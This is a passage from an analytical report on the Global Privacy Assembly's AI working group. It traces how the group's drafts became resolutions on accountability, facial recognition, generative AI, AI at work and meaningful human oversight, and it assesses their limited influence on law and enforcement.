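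The level of each risk depends on how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Suppose the vendor tests the program on equally qualified applicants, and it shortlists 40 of 100 men but only 20 of 100 women. Discrimination is then likely, and losing a job opportunity is serious, so the risk is high. However, the Group did not provide a scale for likelihood or severity, so a vendor keen to make a sale could call the same risk moderate. The Group also did not set a level of risk at which an organisation should abandon a system.

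The companies would then choose mitigating measures from the Group's long list. The Group did not match the measures to particular risks, so the choice takes judgement. The vendor could replace unrepresentative training data and document each retraining. The retailer could monitor its shortlists, tell applicants about the program, and have a person reconsider disputed rejections.

Some of these measures conflict. To monitor its shortlists for bias, the retailer would need to record which applicants are women, but the Group also wanted organisations to use as little personal data as possible. One of its suggestions was synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones. The vendor could use synthetic applications to check whether a woman's name lowers a score, but they would be less useful for finding out how real female applicants fare.

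The Group's members also differed somewhat over what to tell people. In the report, the Group wanted organisations to inform people when using AI on personal data to make decisions or recommendations or to build profiles. At the IGF, Sophia Ignatidou of the United Kingdom's authority said that people should know about automation in decisions with a major effect on their lives, but that explaining every use would cause "a lot of friction". The retailer would have to inform its applicants under either view.

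The report ends with an accountability matrix, a table in which the Group suggested who should be responsible for identifying, designing, planning and carrying out the measures. The framework covers regulators, researchers, standards organisations, producers and providers, and end users. The "end user" here is the retailer, not the applicant. In this case, it would be sensible for the vendor to fix the training data, the retailer to handle notices and human review, and the data protection authority to inspect both.

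Overall responsibility stays with the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data. The retailer therefore could not excuse a biased shortlist by blaming the vendor. This is a good rule for applicants, who usually deal only with the employer, but the retailer can meet it only if the vendor shares enough about how the program works. The companies would also have to repeat the whole process whenever the vendor retrains the program or the retailer uses it for something new, such as promotions.

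An audience member at the IGF asked whether the Group had compared its framework with the OECD's work on managing AI risks. Singh answered that the Group had looked at other frameworks and that some overlap was likely, but that these often left out the specifics of data protection. That is a fair defence of the nine aspects, which are the most detailed part of the report, but it is less convincing for the risk process, which is fairly generic. A footnote to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on AI and Employment* (2023) lists a US government framework and an international standard as tools for assessing risk before referring readers to the Group's own.

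## From work item to adopted resolution

The Group has no vote in the closed session, so a work item becomes an Assembly position only if individual authorities sponsor it. The rapporteurs write a draft, often after a survey, and the Group revises it. One or more authorities then sponsor the draft, find co-sponsors and submit it to the session.

A resolution's sponsors are usually, but not always, the authorities that drafted it. The Group's first plan named Canada and Hong Kong as leads on accountability, but Canada signed the finished resolution only as a co-sponsor. Mexico and Italy helped Canada with the item on human review, but neither co-sponsored the resulting resolution.

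The cover page of a resolution also doesn't always show who wrote it. The sponsors of the resolutions on employment and human oversight explicitly submitted them on the Group's behalf. The resolution on generative AI has no such note, although the Group had said in the Global Privacy Assembly's July 2023 report that it was working on a draft.

| Adopted | Subject | The Group's part |
|---|---|---|
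| 2020 | Accountability for AI | Ran a survey and wrote the draft |
| 2020 | Facial recognition | Received the task of writing principles with the enforcement group |
| 2022 | Principles for facial recognition | Wrote them with the enforcement group |
| 2023 | Generative AI | Wrote the draft, which the EDPS sponsored |
| 2023 | AI and employment | Ran a survey and wrote the draft |
| 2025 | Human oversight | Wrote the draft, which Canada submitted |
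| 2025 | Training data | None known; Australia submitted the text |
| 2026 | AI in education | None known; linked to the digital education group |
| 2026 | Agentic AI | Unclear |

The Assembly adopted nothing specifically on AI in 2021 or 2024, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Adopted Resolutions*, an online list.

### Accountability: 14 measures become 12

The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on Accountability in the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) has the survey results attached, which makes its drafting the easiest to follow. Hong Kong, Colombia, Germany and the United Kingdom were the main sponsors, and 13 other authorities co-sponsored it, but the CNIL, a co-chair of the Group, was not among them.

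| Measure in the survey | In the adopted text |
|---|---|
| Assess the ethical impact beforehand | Kept, as an assessment of the impact on human rights |
| Test robustness and reliability | Kept, with accuracy, security and bias added |
| Keep records | Kept, with testing added |
| Disclose the ethical impact assessment | Kept, as results of the privacy and human rights assessment |
| Disclose the use of AI | Kept, with the data and logic involved |
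| Monitor performance | Kept, with prompt action on problems |
| Ensure human oversight of decisions | Replaced by an identified, accountable person |
| Have a human explain decisions on request | Kept, but the explanation need not come from a human |
| Allow human intervention on request | Kept |
| Provide for whistleblowing | Kept |
| Cooperate with investigations | Replaced by auditability and readiness to demonstrate accountability |
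| Hold the organisation liable for failures | Dropped |
| Hold directors or officers personally liable | Dropped |
| Accredit or certify AI systems | Moved to a request to governments and others |
| (Not in the survey) | Added: discussions with outside groups about wider effects |

Replacing ethics with human rights was probably an improvement. A company can write its own code of ethics and judge its own compliance. It has much less freedom to redefine privacy or equal treatment, because these rights are based on treaties and court decisions.

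The provision for an accountable person is a mixed result. If a program turned someone down for a flat, the applicant would have a named contact who could start a re-examination of the decision. The survey's wording implied that this contact would also supervise the program's ordinary decisions, but the contact would not have to do so. The Assembly returned to this subject in 2025.

Auditability is more demanding than the measure it replaced. A company that never recorded how it built or tested its system could cooperate with an investigation and still have nothing useful to hand over. To make the system auditable, the company has to prepare for an audit in advance.

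The removal of liability is harder to justify. The work item was for a statement on the "accountability and liability of human actors", and most respondents had rated an organisation's liability as important. The authorities kept only an affirmation in the preamble that humans remain responsible for how AI systems operate, and gave no reason. They may have thought it pointless to ask companies to make themselves liable, because that is a job for legislators and courts. But they also encouraged governments to consider clarifying the law on accountability, and could have mentioned liability there.

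They moved certification to such a passage, encouraging governments, standards bodies and companies to develop it with data protection authorities. This makes sense because a company needs someone else to certify it.

The authorities urged organisations "to consider implementing" the 12 measures. A company could meet this request by considering all 12 and rejecting them. In a slightly firmer request, the authorities urged organisations to implement measures appropriate to the risk to human rights. The Assembly also called on its members to promote the measures, but did not require them to report back.

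### Facial recognition

The Assembly commissioned principles on facial recognition in October 2020 and adopted them in Istanbul in October 2022, at a meeting of more than 120 authorities. There are six principles, according to Biometric Update's *Global data privacy regulators set resolution on facial recognition at annual meeting*. They require an organisation to have a clear legal basis and to establish that its use of the technology is reasonable, necessary and proportionate. An airport that wants to compare every passenger with a wanted list, for example, would have to explain why passport checks are not enough.

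Authorities had found, among other faults, problems with the legal basis for the trials at Brussels Airport and Grab, so the principles deal with a problem that members had met in practice. The Group shares credit for the principles with the enforcement cooperation group. The joint team planned to check whether industry applied them, but the Group's annual reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025 contain no results from that check.

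### Generative AI

The Group reacted much faster to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Members were concerned that companies were releasing these systems to the public, often without assessing them first. The Assembly adopted its *Resolution on Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023) in Bermuda, less than a year after ChatGPT became available. The EDPS was the only sponsor, and the 19 co-sponsors included the Council of Europe, an observer.

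The authorities applied nine familiar data protection principles to the organisations that develop, provide and use such systems. Suppose a woman describes her illness on a public forum, and a developer copies the forum to train a chatbot. The developer needs a lawful basis for collecting her post, even though anyone can read it. It should train on the post only if the chatbot's purpose requires this, and only after a data protection impact assessment. Where the law requires a legal basis, the developer must also identify one for the content the chatbot generates, including any reply that repeats her diagnosis to a stranger.

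She should also be able to have her data erased where the law provides for it. This is probably the hardest part to carry out. The authorities asked for "appropriate technical and organisational measures" but did not explain how to remove one post from a model already trained on it.

Other requirements are more technical. Developers should protect their systems against hidden instructions in the material they read, and against attempts to extract personal data from a trained model. They should allow independent audits and avoid premature claims about accuracy. The authorities also asked for computing targets that reduce energy use, so a small part of the Group's abandoned work on the environment reached an adopted text.

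The authorities used "must" far more often in the resolution than in the Declaration. For instance, developers must establish that a system is "both legal and safe" before launch. However, the resolution has no test for safety, and it is not binding despite the stronger verb.

The members also committed to enforcing existing law on generative AI, coordinating that enforcement, and sharing developments through the Group. They agreed to consider presenting an interim report in 2024 and further texts in 2025. The Group produced the interim report on time, but the 2025 resolution closest to the subject came from Australia.

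### AI at work

The Assembly adopted its *Resolution on Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (2023) at the same meeting, two and a half years after the first discussion. The United Kingdom, Germany and Italy sponsored it, with 12 co-sponsors.

The sponsors attached a full report on the 2022 survey, including the figures missing from the Group's annual summary. There were 29 replies, 20 of them from Europe, which is a narrow basis for a global text. Asked for the three most significant risks, 15 respondents chose a lack of transparency, 10 chose bias and eight chose a lack of meaningful human intervention. Only eight respondents knew of an investigation or legal action in their jurisdiction over AI in the workplace.

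The resolution has 13 points, most of which follow from these worries. For example, a warehouse that plans to rank its workers with AI and dismiss the slowest should tell the workers and their union how the system works before switching it on. A dismissed worker should be able to see the data and the profile behind the decision, and get an explanation of her own case. She should also be able to contest the decision and have a person review it, with a record of the review. The warehouse could not easily rely on her consent, because workers are rarely free to refuse their employer.

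On trade unions, the drafters went further than the survey. No respondent chose broader human rights, such as freedom of assembly, as one of the three main risks, but the authorities still wanted unions to take part in decisions about managing work with AI, and warned that monitoring could hinder people from organising. Respondents could choose only three risks, so the survey result is not a strong objection to the drafters' position.

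The strictest passage concerns systems that infer workers' emotions. The authorities thought employers should be prohibited from using these systems in most cases, but put this in the preamble rather than in the 13 points. The Assembly also promised to update the survey "when appropriate" and asked members to help organisations apply the text.

### Meaningful human oversight

The Group's work item was about human review. The resolution that the Global Privacy Assembly adopted in September 2025 covers human oversight, which is broader. Oversight applies to the whole decision-making process, and review is the part that takes place after a decision, when the person affected can give their side.

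The authorities did not define "meaningful" in a single sentence. They listed six considerations, "some or all" of which may affect whether oversight is meaningful. Suppose a city's computer system recommends whose housing benefit to stop, and a case officer has to confirm each recommendation:

- **Agency:** She can reject a recommendation without fearing for her job.
- **Clarity of role:** She knows whether she is checking a decision, accepting or rejecting a recommendation, or treating it as one piece of evidence among several.
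- **Knowledge and expertise:** She understands the benefit rules, the system's limitations, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much.
- **Resources:** She has a reasonable workload, enough time, and information about the system's logic and training data. She may also need to ask the tenant questions.
- **Timing and effectiveness:** She sees the case before the payments stop.
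- **Evaluation and accountability:** Her managers judge her on how carefully she checked, whatever the outcome, and the city remains accountable for the decision.

The authorities considered oversight unlikely to be meaningful if people can get help only after they have felt the effects of a decision. In the 2019 consultation, the European Banking Federation had wanted this kind of later review, provided on request.

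They also considered a decision fully automated if it lacked sufficient and meaningful human oversight. This matters in countries where people have a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions. The city could not avoid that right by paying someone to approve every decision without reviewing it.

The authorities suggested testing oversight with "secret shopping", in which an organisation deliberately gives its overseers wrong decisions and counts how many they catch. If the city put 20 bad recommendations for invented tenants in the officer's queue and she confirmed 15, it would know that her review was a weak safeguard. The test is useful because an officer who never rejects a recommendation may be working with an excellent system or may not be reading the files, and ordinary figures don't distinguish between the two.

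The officer should also document her decisions, especially rejections, so that the city can look for patterns in the system's mistakes and her own. The authorities did not set a pass mark for the secret test or ask organisations to publish the results, so a regulator would have to request them.

The authorities acknowledged that oversight cannot make up for bad design, and that some systems make decisions too quickly for people to check each one. For those systems, they suggested checking a sample of the decisions.

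The US Federal Trade Commission, a member of the Group, abstained, and the resolution gives no reason. This was the only abstention noted in that year's public documents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *GPA 2025* (2025). The published texts on accountability, generative AI and employment record no abstentions or reservations. That does not prove that everyone voted for them, because a member's dissent appears only if the member requests it.

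The Assembly gave the Group two follow-up tasks: to share practical experience of human oversight, and to develop resources that help authorities promote it.

### Texts from outside the Group

An authority can take a text on AI to the Assembly without the Group. The Australian commissioner, for example, submitted the *Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure of personal data* (2025), which deals with training data, in its own name. As a member of the Group, Australia may have discussed the draft with the others, but the Group did not list the resolution among its work items in July 2025.

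The text partly overlaps with the 2023 resolution on generative AI. The Future of Privacy Forum reported that the text's eight principles include the rule that personal data is not automatically lawful to use because it is publicly available. Developers should also consider whether they can train a model without personal data. The members again promised to coordinate enforcement. The think tank noted that none of that year's resolutions addressed regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, or the push to simplify regulation.

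The Assembly returned to Brussels in November 2026. According to the CNIL's *AI and Education*, it adopted resolutions on AI in education, agentic AI, privacy-enhancing technologies, data protection in the fight against money laundering and terrorist financing, and the exchange of best practice. Agentic AI systems carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

The education resolution is linked to the Assembly's digital education group, which the CNIL chairs. According to the Global Privacy Assembly, the group consulted members on AI in education in 2025 to find subjects for joint action. The resolution has 11 principles, starting with the best interests of the child, and six commitments, including one to encourage members to write further guidelines based on it.

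It is unclear whether the Group drafted any of the 2026 texts. The one on agentic AI is the most likely, since the subject falls within the Group's mandate and doesn't obviously belong to another working group. But the Group's plan, published in July 2025 in the Global Privacy Assembly's report on its work, had no item on AI agents. The plan did leave room for more items, and Australia had just shown that a single authority could draft a resolution.

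### What happened after adoption

The clearest use of the resolutions is in later ones. In 2025 the authorities cited the 2020 resolution on the accountable person and the employment resolution on human review and training. The Group's drafts have therefore built on one another, but this is evidence of influence only within the Assembly.

There is less evidence from the members' own countries. Kenya's authority refers organisations to the resolution on generative AI. In the Global Privacy Assembly's 2024 interim report, the Group noted that guidance from Guernsey and Korea covered all the resolution's principles, and that New Zealand's covered all but individual rights. But all three authorities had published this guidance between May and September 2023, before the Assembly voted, so the resolution probably summarised what they already thought.

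Canada's privacy commissioners published nine principles for generative AI two months after the vote, and the EDPS followed with advice to EU institutions in June 2024. The resolution is more likely to have influenced these documents. But the EDPS had sponsored the resolution, Canada's commissioner had co-sponsored it, and both were applying their own privacy laws, so they might have written much the same guidance without it.

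The Group's annual reports from 2023 to 2025 name no law or company policy that came from a resolution. Legislation partly influenced the resolution on human oversight, since the authorities noted in 2025 that some AI legislation already required such oversight.

This supports the objection that non-binding texts change little, since companies and authorities face no penalty for ignoring them. The reply is that the authorities already have binding laws, and the resolutions help them enforce those laws consistently. Organisations need the help too. In the interim report, the Group noted that organisations often struggle to understand how existing law applies to new technologies, one of the lessons from members' support programmes.

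The reply is most convincing where a resolution settles what a legal term means. An EU authority that investigates the housing office could use the six considerations to decide whether the officer's confirmation was real. Hong Kong's commissioner would have less use for them in enforcement, because none of the six principles in its privacy law concerns automated decisions. More regulators may soon need such a test. In *The ADM moment*, Min expects privacy law to do more than AI-specific statutes to govern AI agents. From January 2027, for example, California will require businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions to offer people an opt-out or a human appeal.

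The case is weaker for joint enforcement. Authorities have worked together on ChatGPT, but mostly through national or regional arrangements that did not need the Assembly's resolution. The Ibero-American network of authorities began a coordinated action in August 2023, two months before the Assembly called for coordination. EU authorities worked through a task force of the European Data Protection Board, and Canada's federal and provincial commissioners ran a joint investigation.

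Better evidence may come from the follow-up study of the employment resolution, but the Group had reported no findings from it by July 2025.
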